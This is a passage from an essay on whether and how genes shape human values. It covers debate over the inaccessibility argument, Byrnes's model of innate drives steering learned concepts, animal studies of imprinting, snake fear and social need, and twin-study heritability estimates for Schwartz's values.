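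### Stored examples and crude detectors

A concept may not need a fixed location if a circuit can recognise it by how it behaves. Another commenter gave a deliberately simple example, in which the genome encodes ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, a circuit searches for the neuron that responds most strongly to all ten. Ten greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, at one byte a pixel, would take up only 100 kilobytes, or about 0.013 per cent of the genome's raw capacity.

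The commenter thought the genome could pick out even death this way. Death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. None of these clues defines death, but together they might single out the right neurons, even in people who believe in ghosts.

Pope replied that concepts of death vary too much between cultures, and that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were hardcoded, he would expect it to appear as soon as a child grasped the concept. He also thinks the aversion needs no special circuit, because death interferes with nearly everything else people want. He would hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal, for example, even though evolution didn't prepare him for that. Turner added that unconsciousness and the loss of power are themselves abstract,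 so using them as clues to death doesn't solve the original problem.

The commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears, and had never expected more than a few things to be hardcoded. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether any of those few things could be abstract.

Another difficulty is that the search would itself be a form of learning. A circuit that compared neurons across the cortex would need inputs from a large part of it, and would then have to strengthen the connections that were active when the examples appeared. The innate part would recognise the examples and provide a training signal, but the detector would be learned.

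In another proposal from the same discussion, called proxy matching, a simple innate circuit responds to a cue that usually accompanies the thing that matters. During a critical period, it guides the growth of a more discriminating learned circuit, which then takes over. The standard example is imprinting, by which a chick learns to follow its mother. The commenter extended the idea to jealousy, suggesting that innate circuits for attraction first fix attention on a particular person, and then others, sensitive to smiles, gazes and touches, detect that person's interest in somebody else.

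Turner accepted imprinting but pointed out that it starts from direct sensory input, which he had never said was beyond the genome's reach. He asked what the innate sign of being cheated could be, and couldn't think of one reliable enough to explain why people care so strongly about punishing cheats. He agreed with the suggestion that genes could build a circuit to store the face a child sees most often, but said the circuit would be responding to a familiar face and not to the concept of family, so an adopted child would come to love the people who raised it.

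After the innate signal fires, it might label the learned concept, so that later decisions draw on the concept itself. Or it might only trigger reward, leaving the brain to form whatever concepts help it get more reward. One participant thought both probably happen. Only labelling would give the genome anything like a pointer to a concept, and even then experience would have created the connection.

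### Older controls in the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought Turner had framed the problem wrongly. Organisms found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before any had a cortex, using chemical and bodily control systems that specified many goals. When the cortex evolved, it received signals about the state of the body through interoception and learned partly by predicting them, so evolution didn't have to connect it to those goals concept by concept.

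On this account, learned concepts become tied to the older systems as they form. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response because the brain has learned to associate such people with that bodily state, so the innate system doesn't need a weapon detector. Kulveit believes the genome can target sex and love of family fairly easily this way, though he wasn't sure whether to call the result direct or indirect.

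Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems. But he asked for evidence that they gave the genome access to abstract concepts, and he didn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family any easier to specify.

The scope of Kulveit's point depends on which states the old systems track, and they track more than hunger and pain. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. The circuit works like a simple counter, but it counts something close to dominance. If humans had a comparable circuit, it could influence how attractive they came to find power without containing the concept of power. They would still have to learn from experience to connect a seat on a board with winning.

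### Whether evolution has to scan the brain

Turner had argued that it seems intractable for the genome to scan a brain and find the concept of death. Miller thought this misunderstood evolution. A genetic variant produces a slightly different body or brain, and it spreads if the difference helps its carriers to reproduce, so the genome never has to examine an adaptation and work out how to build it. Miller argued that, by Turner's reasoning, no genome could build a spine, a heart or a retina either.

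Pope answered that he and Turner were making a claim about constraints on mechanism. Facts about chemistry limit how a cell can work without implying that cells don't work. Similarly, the difficulty of connecting innate circuits to learned concepts limits how genes can shape values, and the task is to find out how they do so. In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes wasn't sure he would have put the point in terms of scanning.

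Miller is right that selection needs no foresight, and a chance mutation could connect a reward circuit to the right cells. But the variant will spread only if it has a similar effect in the children who inherit it. Heart valves form among the same types of cells in every embryo, so a variant that improves a parent's valves will tend to improve a child's. If the concept of power occupies different cells in each brain, a variant that rewarded thoughts of power in a mother might reward thoughts of something unrelated, such as furniture, in her son. Selection can't build on an effect that changes so much from one carrier to the next. The comparison with the heart therefore fails for such a concept, although it would hold for any concept that reliably formed in the same place in every brain.

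The argument is compatible with more than a century of research on evolved behaviour, including work on how animals detect kin and avoid death, although Miller also worried that scientists would have to discard that research. An animal's behaviour can serve a purpose without the animal representing that purpose. Mice have a circuit in the brainstem that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. The circuit helps them avoid death, but it needs only a signal from the eyes.

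### What the argument rules out

The inaccessibility argument allows for genes to influence values such as power or care for one's family, and both Turner and Pope accept that they do. Genes can affect how rewarding people find company, how fast they learn from punishment and how their brains develop, and any of these could affect the values they acquire. Pope expects reward circuits to vary genetically from person to person. He reasons that people could not have domesticated foxes by selective breeding if all foxes had inherited the same reward circuits.

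The weaker version, that genes can't wire an innate circuit directly to a learned concept, holds up much better. It is most convincing for concepts such as power, justice or death, which have no single look, sound or bodily feeling. It is less convincing for people and faces, because the brain areas that represent them are in more predictable places than Turner supposed. It barely applies to danger or sex, for which the senses and older control systems supply good signals.

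The weaker version fits well with the fact that people don't reliably have an overriding wish for many descendants, even though few things would have spread their genes more effectively. Byrnes attributes this to the genome's inability to specify which neurons will represent the idea of having many descendants, and adds that some people don't have the idea at all. Another possible explanation is that desires for sex and attachment to children worked well enough before contraception.

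Part of the remaining disagreement concerns the word "direct". Turner says that cells that detect edges are only indirectly specified, even though they develop in nearly everyone with normal sight, because they form through learning. One critic found the distinction ill-defined and proposed a measure to replace it. Let

B = f(G, E),

where G is a person's genome, E the environment and B the resulting brain, and let h(B) be some property of the brain, such as how much the person values power. One can then calculate how much information G carries about h(B), and compare it with how much E carries. A value could owe a great deal to the genome on this measure even if no innate circuit connected to it. But the measure depends on who is in the comparison, since genes that everyone in it shares carry no information about how those people differ.

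Another commenter suggested setting aside the mechanism and asking whether a genetic change can have an isolated effect. If a gene changed how its carriers thought about seeking power and had no other visible effect, the genome would have fine control over that concept, even if the mechanism were indirect. Pope replied that he would still care about the mechanism, because he wanted to know how the genome overcame the obstacle. The commenter's test has an advantage for studying how genes can affect human values, because researchers can look for such effects without first knowing where the brain stores a concept.

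## How innate drives can shape values without containing them

People can fear a spider they have only heard about, and they can feel a rush of pleasure when they realise that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment. No circuit that forms before birth could detect the meaning of a remark. If genes can't wire a reward directly to a learned concept, they must affect such feelings through learning. Byrnes has proposed a detailed account of how they could do so.

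### From a crude cue to a learned concept

Byrnes calls the innate part of the brain (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) the steering subsystem, and the part that learns from scratch the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure involved in fear. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) uses the fear of spiders to show how the two work together:

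1. A fixed circuit in the brainstem receives signals from the eyes and responds to a simple pattern of shape and movement, such as something small that skitters.
2. The circuit sets off an innate reaction. The person feels a jolt of alarm, and their eyes and attention turn to whatever caused it.
3. Small groups of cells, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, receive signals from the cortex and learn which ones tend to be active when the reaction occurs. Byrnes calls these groups short-term predictors.
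4. The predictors can then set off the reaction themselves, in response to the word "spider", a cobweb or a certain corner of the basement.

The fixed circuit contains no concept of a spider. It also fires at centipedes, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still. Development also doesn't require information about where the concept will form, which was the obstacle in the inaccessibility argument, because a predictor receives many unlabelled signals and strengthens its connections to whichever ones prove useful. The useful signals can come from different cells in two people, and both will still come to fear spiders.

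A standard learning rule shows how this might work:

Δwᵢ = α(s − p)cᵢ, where p = Σ wᵢcᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the activity of one signal from the cortex, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, p is the prediction, s is the innate reaction that actually occurs, and α is the learning rate. Byrnes describes the error, s − p, but doesn't commit to this exact rule. Suppose a single signal for "spider" has an activity of 1 at each encounter, the reaction also has a strength of 1, and α is 0.2. The prediction rises from 0 to 0.67 after five encounters and 0.89 after ten.

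If the reaction stopped occurring, the prediction would fade just as quickly. The brainstem circuit stops responding to a spider as soon as a person shuts their eyes, so a brain that learned only from that circuit would soon learn that unseen spiders are harmless. Byrnes proposes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that the prediction feeds into the steering subsystem before that subsystem issues its reward or punishment. Merely believing that a spider is nearby can then produce a real punishment signal. In the formula, s temporarily takes its value from p, so there is no error and the fear persists.

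Attention affects what the predictors learn. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, learning to fear the singer would not help them. The innate reaction therefore pulls their attention to the spider before much learning takes place. Byrnes also thinks the learning rate drops to nearly zero while people are imagining things, so the predictors learn mainly from what is in front of them.

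People learn from pleasant experiences in much the same way. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has therefore come to seem good in itself. His examples are world peace and a nap. A desire fades when it stops predicting reward, so one that lasts for decades must match something the innate drives consistently reward. On this account, a value such as security would be an unusually broad and durable desire.

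### Drives that respond to other people's feelings

Our reactions to other people are harder to explain than our reactions to spiders. Learning that one acquaintance finds you attractive can feel completely different from learning the same about another, although both facts reach the cortex as the same kind of data. A brainstem circuit can detect a face or a voice, but it can't work out what the words mean.

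Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking feed a general signal that one is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. The part of the cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever feeling fits the person in view. If Zoe looks stressed, it represents stress, and a predictor that learned to detect stress from one's own body signals stress to the steering subsystem.

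The brain must also distinguish Zoe's stress from one's own. Byrnes supposes that a second predictor relies on sight instead of bodily feelings. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, this predictor will signal alarm whenever she approaches, even if she is in an excellent mood. His account implies that innate social drives can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has signals for alarm and pleasure but none for things like saxophones.

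He combines these parts in what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. Its effect can be written roughly as

R = F × A × P,

where R is the reward, F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is how important the encounter feels (measured by a brief jump in arousal), and P is the other person's apparent pleasure, which is negative if they seem unhappy. A friend's suffering therefore feels bad and an enemy's feels good, and both feelings are stronger when the stakes seem high. The formula simplifies Byrnes's diagrams, and he thinks that crossing from friend to enemy also changes behaviour in ways that a single number can't capture.

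The same circuit would be enough to make people want to be admired. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face you or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. If most of your rewards come at such moments, you will learn to want other people to be pleased with you, rather than pleased in general. Byrnes calls this approval reward. He also proposes a separate drive to be feared, which produces reward when somebody else shows fear or submission. Psychologists often distinguish between prestige and dominance as kinds of status, and Byrnes attributes the pursuit of prestige mainly to approval reward and the pursuit of dominance mainly to the drive to be feared.

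Byrnes is sure about the innate detectors and the predictors, but he describes the specific social drives he proposes as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The latest version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has the word "sketch" in its title. Nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it, but he accepts that simpler explanations could account for the result, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat.

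### Imprinting in chicks

Animal experiments provide firmer evidence for some of the steps. Soon after hatching, a chick follows its mother and learns to tell her from other hens. *Filial Imprinting* (2026) describes similar learning in some young mammals, including guinea pigs, which recognise their companions by smell.

The innate part of imprinting is unspecific. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005) tested chicks that had hatched in darkness and never seen anything. Researchers showed them points of light, some of which moved like the joints of a walking animal. The chicks preferred to approach the walking patterns, but they did not prefer a hen's movements to those of other animals, and even a cat's movements attracted them. Movement and sound are the cues that most strongly motivate chicks to approach an object, according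 to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* (2022).

*The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* (2024) notes that chicks form lasting attachments to rotating blue boxes in the laboratory. One would expect this kind of error if genes supply a rough cue and leave the rest to learning. In a farmyard, such a cue usually leads chicks to the right target, because the nearest large thing that moves and clucks is usually their mother.

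The innate bias and the learned attachment also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) reports that damage to the forebrain region that probably stores the memory of the mother leaves the chick's preference for face-like objects intact. It also reports that general experience, such as being handled, can bring out this preference. The preference is innate in the sense that a chick can acquire it without seeing a face, but it still needs some stimulation to appear.

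Development controls when the learning happens. According to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* (2023), chicks imprint from about the first to the third day after hatching, and a rapid flow of thyroid hormone into the brain starts this period. Blocking the flow prevents imprinting. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* (2021) notes that the period can last a few days longer if the chick meets no suitable object.

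Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks on a rotating red toy. They gave some chicks thyroid hormone and others a drug that blocks its production, then tested whether the chicks preferred an animation of a walking chick to one of simple movement in a line. Training on the toy can strengthen the preference for animal-like movement, even though the toy doesn't move like an animal, and the hormone makes chicks more sensitive to this effect.

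Imprinting shows that genes can produce a strong attachment to one individual whose appearance they could not have specified. But as Turner pointed out, imprinting starts from direct sensory input. The experiments therefore support the first steps of Byrnes's account but provide little evidence about how far a reward can spread.

### Fear of snakes

Experiments on monkeys' fear of snakes show that innate biases can also favour some lessons over others. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories usually have no fear of snakes, but they can acquire it by watching another monkey panic. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1990), in *Selective associations in the observational conditioning of fear in rhesus monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object this way. They edited videotapes so that a monkey appeared to react with similar terror to either a snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys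 that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

To test whether the flowers were simply harder to notice or remember, Cook and Mineka used the same images in a task in which monkeys had to tell pictures apart to get food. The monkeys learned equally quickly from snakes and flowers, so their difficulty with flowers was specific to learning fear.

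Researchers once took such results as evidence for a fear system prepared for certain dangers. Many now favour a more modest explanation, that people and other primates have innate biases to notice snake-like shapes and movements but learn the fear itself. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009), in *The narrow fellow in the grass*, found that babies of 9 to 10 months reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. But babies of 7 to 18 months looked longer at a moving snake when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one.

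This fits Byrnes's view that attention determines what the predictors learn. But attention doesn't fully explain the monkeys' behaviour, because they evidently paid enough attention to the flowers to learn about food. Something must make snakes easier to associate with fear in particular. An innate detector that produced a faint alarm of its own would be enough, as would a predictor that receives more signals from cells tuned to long, winding shapes, and neither requires an innate concept of a snake.

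### The need for company

The clearest view of an innate social drive comes from mice. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer they had been apart, the more of that time they spent interacting. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need that had built up over five days alone. Like hunger, the need grew with deprivation and subsided once it was met.

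The researchers recorded the activity of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing as soon as the mouse had company. Another group was inactive during isolation and active during the reunion. Neither group responded this way to food or to the stress of hanging by the tail. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* reports that Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares the system to a counter that keeps track of how much company the animal needs.

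Liu and colleagues then used light to switch on the isolation cells in mice that had company. These mice sought more contact with others, and longer stimulation strengthened the effect. Switching the cells off in isolated mice made them less sociable. Mice also avoided a chamber in which the light activated the cells, so the signal is evidently unpleasant. Most of these tests used fewer than a dozen animals, but recording and stimulation both implicate the same cells.

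A simple cue satisfies the need. Mice use touch to judge whether they have company, and mice from a strain that goes blind seek out their companions as keenly as mice of the same strain whose sight has been restored. The circuit can motivate a mouse to return to its group without any concept of a sister or a friend.

Its effects also run along separate paths. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) stimulated the cells' connections to two other parts of the brain in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, an earlier version of the study. Activating the path to the habenula, which handles unpleasant experiences, made mice avoid the place where it happened but didn't change how much they ate or socialised. Activating the path to the arcuate nucleus, which helps to control appetite, made them eat less without any sign of distress.

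The strength of the drive depends on genes. The researchers compared six strains, some of which sought only a little more contact after isolation, while one sought much more. After three days alone, the most sensitive strain had about as many isolation cells as a moderately sensitive one, but its cells were more active. Genetic differences had apparently changed the signal's strength but not what it responded to.

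These experiments show that a drive for company exists in mice and identify part of its circuit. They don't test whether the drive leads to anything like a value. A person who grew up with a strong need for company might come to care about family, a football club or a religious congregation, and the circuit would not determine which.

### How one drive could lead to power or to scholarship

The following example applies Byrnes's account to two imaginary girls, Nadia and Ruth, who have equally strong innate drives to be admired. It is a model, and no study has traced the origin of a real person's values in this way.

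| Stage | Nadia | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose attention excites her most | Her grandmother, the mayor of a small town | Her uncle, a historian |
| What earns a warm look from that person | Organising her cousins and settling their quarrels | Asking a question he can't answer |
| Thought that comes just before the reward | Other people do as I say | I have understood something |
| What she later imagines others admiring | Herself in charge | Herself as the author of a book |
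| Value in adult life | Power | Scholarship |

The innate circuit does the same thing in both girls. It detects eye contact, a feeling that the encounter is important and signs that the adult is pleased, then produces a reward. It doesn't detect whether the adult is a mayor or a historian. Byrnes thinks that approval from intimidating or influential people is especially rewarding, partly because of innate reactions (to height, for instance) and partly because children learn who can affect their lives.

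Reward makes the preceding thought seem good. On one occasion, Nadia may be thinking that her cousins are finally standing in line. But over several years she is rewarded on hundreds of occasions, and all they have in common is that other people follow her instructions. The concept she learns becomes more abstract because this abstract pattern predicts the reward better than any detail does.

The wish can then persist after the grandmother is gone. *Social drives 2* (2025) argues that people also get a small reward from imagining how they would look to those they admire, and that they may do this 10,000 times a day. That figure, about once every six seconds over 16 waking hours, is a guess. But if the habit is anywhere near as common as Byrnes thinks, Nadia can feel some of her grandmother's approval whenever she pictures herself taking charge.

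Byrnes thinks the same habit shapes which wishes people regard as truly their own. His example is a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers, they will see the walk as what they really want and the book as a weakness, and the reverse if their friends admire readers. Similarly, Ruth might sometimes enjoy giving orders but regard it as a lapse, while she would use willpower to finish a difficult book.

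Adult life can reinforce both values. People in office tend to surround themselves with flatterers, so power brings Nadia more of the approval that led her to want it. Ruth finds colleagues who admire learning. If either came to live among people who despised what she valued, the model predicts that she would gradually change her mind or look for new friends.

A strong drive to be feared would instead give Nadia a taste for humiliating her rivals, and it might do the same for Ruth at academic conferences. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes suggests that some sociopathic people have very little approval reward but may have a strong drive for dominance. If so, two people could score high on Schwartz's value of power because of different drives.

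A simpler possible explanation is that Nadia learned to want power because it helps people get food, safety and comfort, without any social drive. The two explanations make different predictions about power that nobody admires. If Nadia wants power because it brings approval, controlling events in secret should appeal to her much less than holding office. But imagining an admirer can also be somewhat rewarding, so the model is difficult to refute. A convincing test would require measuring the strength of the drive in childhood, before the values have formed.

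### What genes can adjust

Genes have several ways of influencing values on this route, and each leaves room for characteristic mistakes.

| What genes can set | Example | Mistake to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | Animal-like movement attracts chicks | A chick becomes attached to a rotating box |
| The strength of the reward or alarm | Some strains of mice react more strongly to isolation | A signal is so strong that the animal or person avoids its source |
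| Timing | Chicks imprint in the first few days | The chick learns from whatever happens to be present then |
| Learning rates and attention | An alarm turns attention to the spider | The person becomes afraid of something else they were thinking about |
| Large-scale wiring | Some cortical signals reach a predictor and others don't | The predictor can't learn from the best available clue |

Drives can change much later than imprinting occurs. Sexual desire rises at puberty, for example, and a drive may also weaken with age. *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life*, in Science Connected Magazine, describes experiments in which a few hours of isolation activated hunger neurons in young mice but not in adults. The neurons became quiet again when the young mice rejoined their siblings or peers.

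Small differences in these settings could have large effects on what a person comes to care about. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts when she glimpses a stranger or overhears a distant voice but does react when somebody looks her in the eye. Nearly all her social rewards would come when other people are thinking about her, so she would care more about being admired than about other people's happiness. He suggests that many autistic people react strongly to distant voices and glimpses of people but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and so develop more compassion than desire for admiration. Both explanations are conjectures, and he hasn't checked his prediction that people with low arousal tend to be more interested in status than in compassion.

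Such a circuit would sometimes produce sympathy where it isn't warranted and fail to produce it where it is. *Social drives 1* gives the examples of concern for teddy bears and indifference to the suffering of slaves. People can also turn off their sympathy by looking away, treating the sufferer as an enemy, or persuading themselves that the person is fine. An innate circuit that contained the value "reduce suffering" should be harder to escape, whereas looking away would be a natural response to a circuit that punishes the sight or thought of an unhappy friend.

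### The case for more specific mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists accept that learning matters, but many think the innate machinery is more specialised than this. Kin recognition is one of their best examples. In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides asked roughly 600 people how often they did favours for each of their siblings and how disgusted they would be by sex with that sibling. They proposed that the brain uses two cues to estimate relatedness, seeing one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn and living with the sibling during childhood.

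People who had seen their mother caring for a newborn sibling reported strong altruism and disgust no matter how long they had lived together. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and both their responses were stronger the longer they had lived with the older sibling. One estimate of relatedness thus seemed to influence two very different motives, and a general habit of liking familiar people would not explain this.

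But the study relied on people's reports and couldn't show that the rule is innate. Other evidence is mixed. On Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together, very few later married someone from their own group. Many researchers took this as proof that the children's brains had mistaken their peers for siblings. However, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up this way and found little sign of sexual aversion. Some recalled being attracted to members of their group.

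Even if Lieberman and her colleagues are right, the mechanism resembles imprinting in relying on cues that usually accompany kinship, so it would treat an adopted child who arrived early enough as a sibling. But the first cue is harder to detect than any a chick uses, since a child must recognise both its mother and the baby in her arms. A brainstem circuit could hardly do this without learned concepts.

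Cheater detection is a more direct challenge. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the right choices are A and 7. Usually fewer than 30 per cent of people get such problems right. When the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to find those who break it, about 65 to 80 per cent succeed. Cosmides argued in 1989 that people have an evolved mechanism for spotting cheats.

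Supporters of this view also point to a man with damage to both sides of the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) found that he solved 70 per cent of problems about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of those about cheating, although the two kinds had the same logical form. This gap is hard to explain if one general ability handles both, but the evidence comes from a single patient with extensive damage.

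Critics think the results depend mostly on how the task is worded. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995), Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto found that many more people chose the right cards when the context made those cards seem relevant, even if the rule had nothing to do with social exchange. Others object that checking whether people obey a rule is a different problem from checking whether a rule is true. The dispute is unsettled, and none of the experiments was designed to distinguish an innate mechanism from one people acquire through years of bargaining, sharing and being cheated. People could also be good at spotting cheats without wanting to punish them.

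Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed set of specialised mechanisms for learning social norms, obeying them and punishing anyone who breaks them. Byrnes thinks approval reward can explain most of this behaviour. Children copy the rules of people they admire, so a 13-year-old may adopt the customs of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

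A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that approval can't explain how punishment began, because punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary conflicts of interest. If one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi, each is an obstacle to the other and may become a target of her anger. People then learn that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what that person does, and they can show anger to win approval. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how the brain comes to treat an obstructive sister as an enemy, and that step might require a specialised mechanism.

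## What twin and family studies find about values

If genes can make one person's need for company or admiration stronger than another's, people who share more DNA should have more similar values. Relatives tend to have similar values, but most close relatives have also lived in the same home, so researchers can't tell from this similarity alone whether it comes from genes or upbringing. They can separate the two by studying twins.

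### How the twin method works

Identical (monozygotic) twins grow from one fertilised egg and have almost exactly the same DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic) twins grow from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same family at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, the likely reason is that they share more DNA.

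Researchers measure the resemblance with a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no help at all. They then divide the variance, a measure of how widely people's scores differ, into three parts:

- Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences.
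- The shared environment (c²) is everything non-genetic that makes people raised together more alike, such as the family's religion or income.
- The non-shared environment (e²) is everything non-genetic that makes them differ, including separate friends, chance events in brain development and errors of measurement.

Heritability describes differences among people in a population, not the makeup of any one person. If the heritability of valuing power were 40 per cent, that would not mean genes supplied 40 per cent of a particular person's desire for it. Heritability can also change without any change in people's DNA. If a country gave all its children a similar upbringing, upbringing would account for less of the difference between them, and heritability would rise.

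Identical twins have all their genetic influences in common, and fraternal twins have half. Both have the whole of the shared environment in common. The correlations should therefore be

rMZ = h² + c² for identical twins, and

rDZ = ½h² + c² for fraternal twins.

Solving these equations gives three formulas that go back to the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ), c² = 2rDZ − rMZ, e² = 1 − rMZ.

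Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins at 0.20. Heritability is then twice the difference, or 40 per cent. The non-shared environment accounts for the other 60 per cent, and the shared environment for none.

If fraternal twins instead correlate at only 0.10, the formulas give a heritability of 60 per cent, a shared environment of minus 20 per cent and a non-shared environment of 60 per cent. A negative share is impossible, and genes can't explain 60 per cent of the variation if people with the same genes correlate at only 0.40.

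Fraternal twins can be less than half as alike as identical twins because of chance in a small sample, or because of non-additive effects, where the effect of a variant depends on which other variants the person carries. People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and some variants have an effect only if both copies match. Identical twins always have the same pair of copies, while fraternal twins inherit the same pair only a quarter of the time. If every genetic influence worked this way, a heritability of 40 per cent would produce correlations of 0.40 for identical twins and 0.10 for fraternal twins. Falconer's formula is therefore likely to overstate heritability when twins show this pattern.

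Most researchers now fit statistical models to the data instead. These models give a range of uncertainty for each estimate and don't allow negative shares, but they use the same comparison.

### Estimates for Schwartz's values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. In a small study, only a large estimate is likely to be significant, so the typical heritability is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

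An Australian study measured all ten of Schwartz's values in 690 twins aged 18 to 33, including 133 complete identical pairs and 138 fraternal pairs. The twins answered the full 40-item portrait questionnaire that Kandler and colleagues shortened for the German children. The table compares the heritability estimates from the two studies, with 95 per cent uncertainty ranges for the Australian figures.

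| Value | Australian adults | German children |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 11% (0 to 39%) | 21% |
| Achievement | 0% (0 to 25%) | 47% |
| Hedonism | 18% (0 to 36%) | 12% |
| Stimulation | 19% (0 to 33%) | 23% |
| Self-direction | 15% (0 to 42%) | 39% |
| Universalism | 33% (0 to 47%) | Not measured |
| Benevolence | 28% (4 to 42%) | 40% |
| Tradition | 38% (1 to 62%) | Not measured |
| Conformity | 38% (20 to 50%) | 27% |
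| Security | 31% (0 to 44%) | 0% |

The two studies differ on which values are most heritable. Their estimates for the eight values they share correlate at about −0.4, so a value that ranks high in one study is, if anything, more likely to rank low in the other. In the Australian sample, the range excludes zero only for benevolence, tradition and conformity.

Scores for power as a value correlated at 0.25 among the Australian identical twins and 0.19 among the fraternal twins. Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 12 per cent, a shared environment of 13 per cent and a non-shared environment of 75 per cent, very close to the full statistical model's estimates. But the pattern differed between the sexes. Identical twins were much more alike than fraternal twins among women (0.40 against 0.11) but less alike among men (0.04 against 0.17). The men's figures come from only 50 identical and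 29 fraternal pairs, so the difference may well be due to chance.

The results for achievement are harder to explain. The Australian model used correlations of 0.10 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, which indicate no genetic contribution. Among the German children, the correlations were 0.49 for identical twins, 0.04 for same-sex fraternal twins and 0.20 for opposite-sex fraternal twins. This pattern suggests non-additive genetic effects, and Kandler and colleagues attributed about 38 per cent of the variation to additive genetic effects and 9 per cent to non-additive ones.

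Scoring may also contribute to the difference. The German scores are relative to each child's average rating, while the Australian researchers appear to have used the raw ratings, which also reflect how readily a person agrees with any portrait.

Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, describe the Australian result for achievement as an exception to other twin studies, which had attributed between 11 and 68 per cent of the variation in values to genes. They tested 62 identical and 112 same-sex fraternal pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds. Each child sorted 20 cartoons, two for each value, into five levels of importance. One cartoon for power was captioned "to be rich and powerful". Different experimenters tested the two twins in each pair, so that neither twin could influence the other.

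The researchers combined power and achievement into self-enhancement and reported a heritability of 47 per cent, a figure that depends on leaving the shared environment out of the model. The correlations were 0.45 for identical twins and 0.28 for fraternal twins, from which Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 34 per cent and a shared environment of 11 per cent. The full model gave almost the same estimates, 33 and 11 per cent. The sample was too small to distinguish 11 per cent from zero, so the researchers dropped the shared environment, leaving genes to account for all of the twins' similarity. This simplification is standard, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In the full model, heritability could lie anywhere between 0 and 61 per cent.

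Their estimates for the other groups of values don't depend on this choice. They estimated heritability at 29 per cent for self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) and 31 per cent for conservation. For openness to change, identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, so there was no detectable genetic contribution, although the data are consistent with one of up to 40 per cent.

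The German children were about a year and a half older on average, and the heritability estimates for their self-direction and stimulation, both part of openness to change, were well above zero. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that genes may affect openness more at later ages, when children have more freedom to follow their own inclinations. Chance could also explain the difference between two samples of this size.

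### What parents pass on

A child who values power as much as her mother does may have inherited the tendency or learned it at home. Twins alone can't show which, because the shared environment in a twin study includes everything that twins have in common, from their parents to their classmates. Kandler and colleagues therefore also collected ratings from the twins' biological parents, 388 mothers and 249 fathers. In their model, the correlation between a mother and her child is

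½a²(1 + μ) + m + μf,

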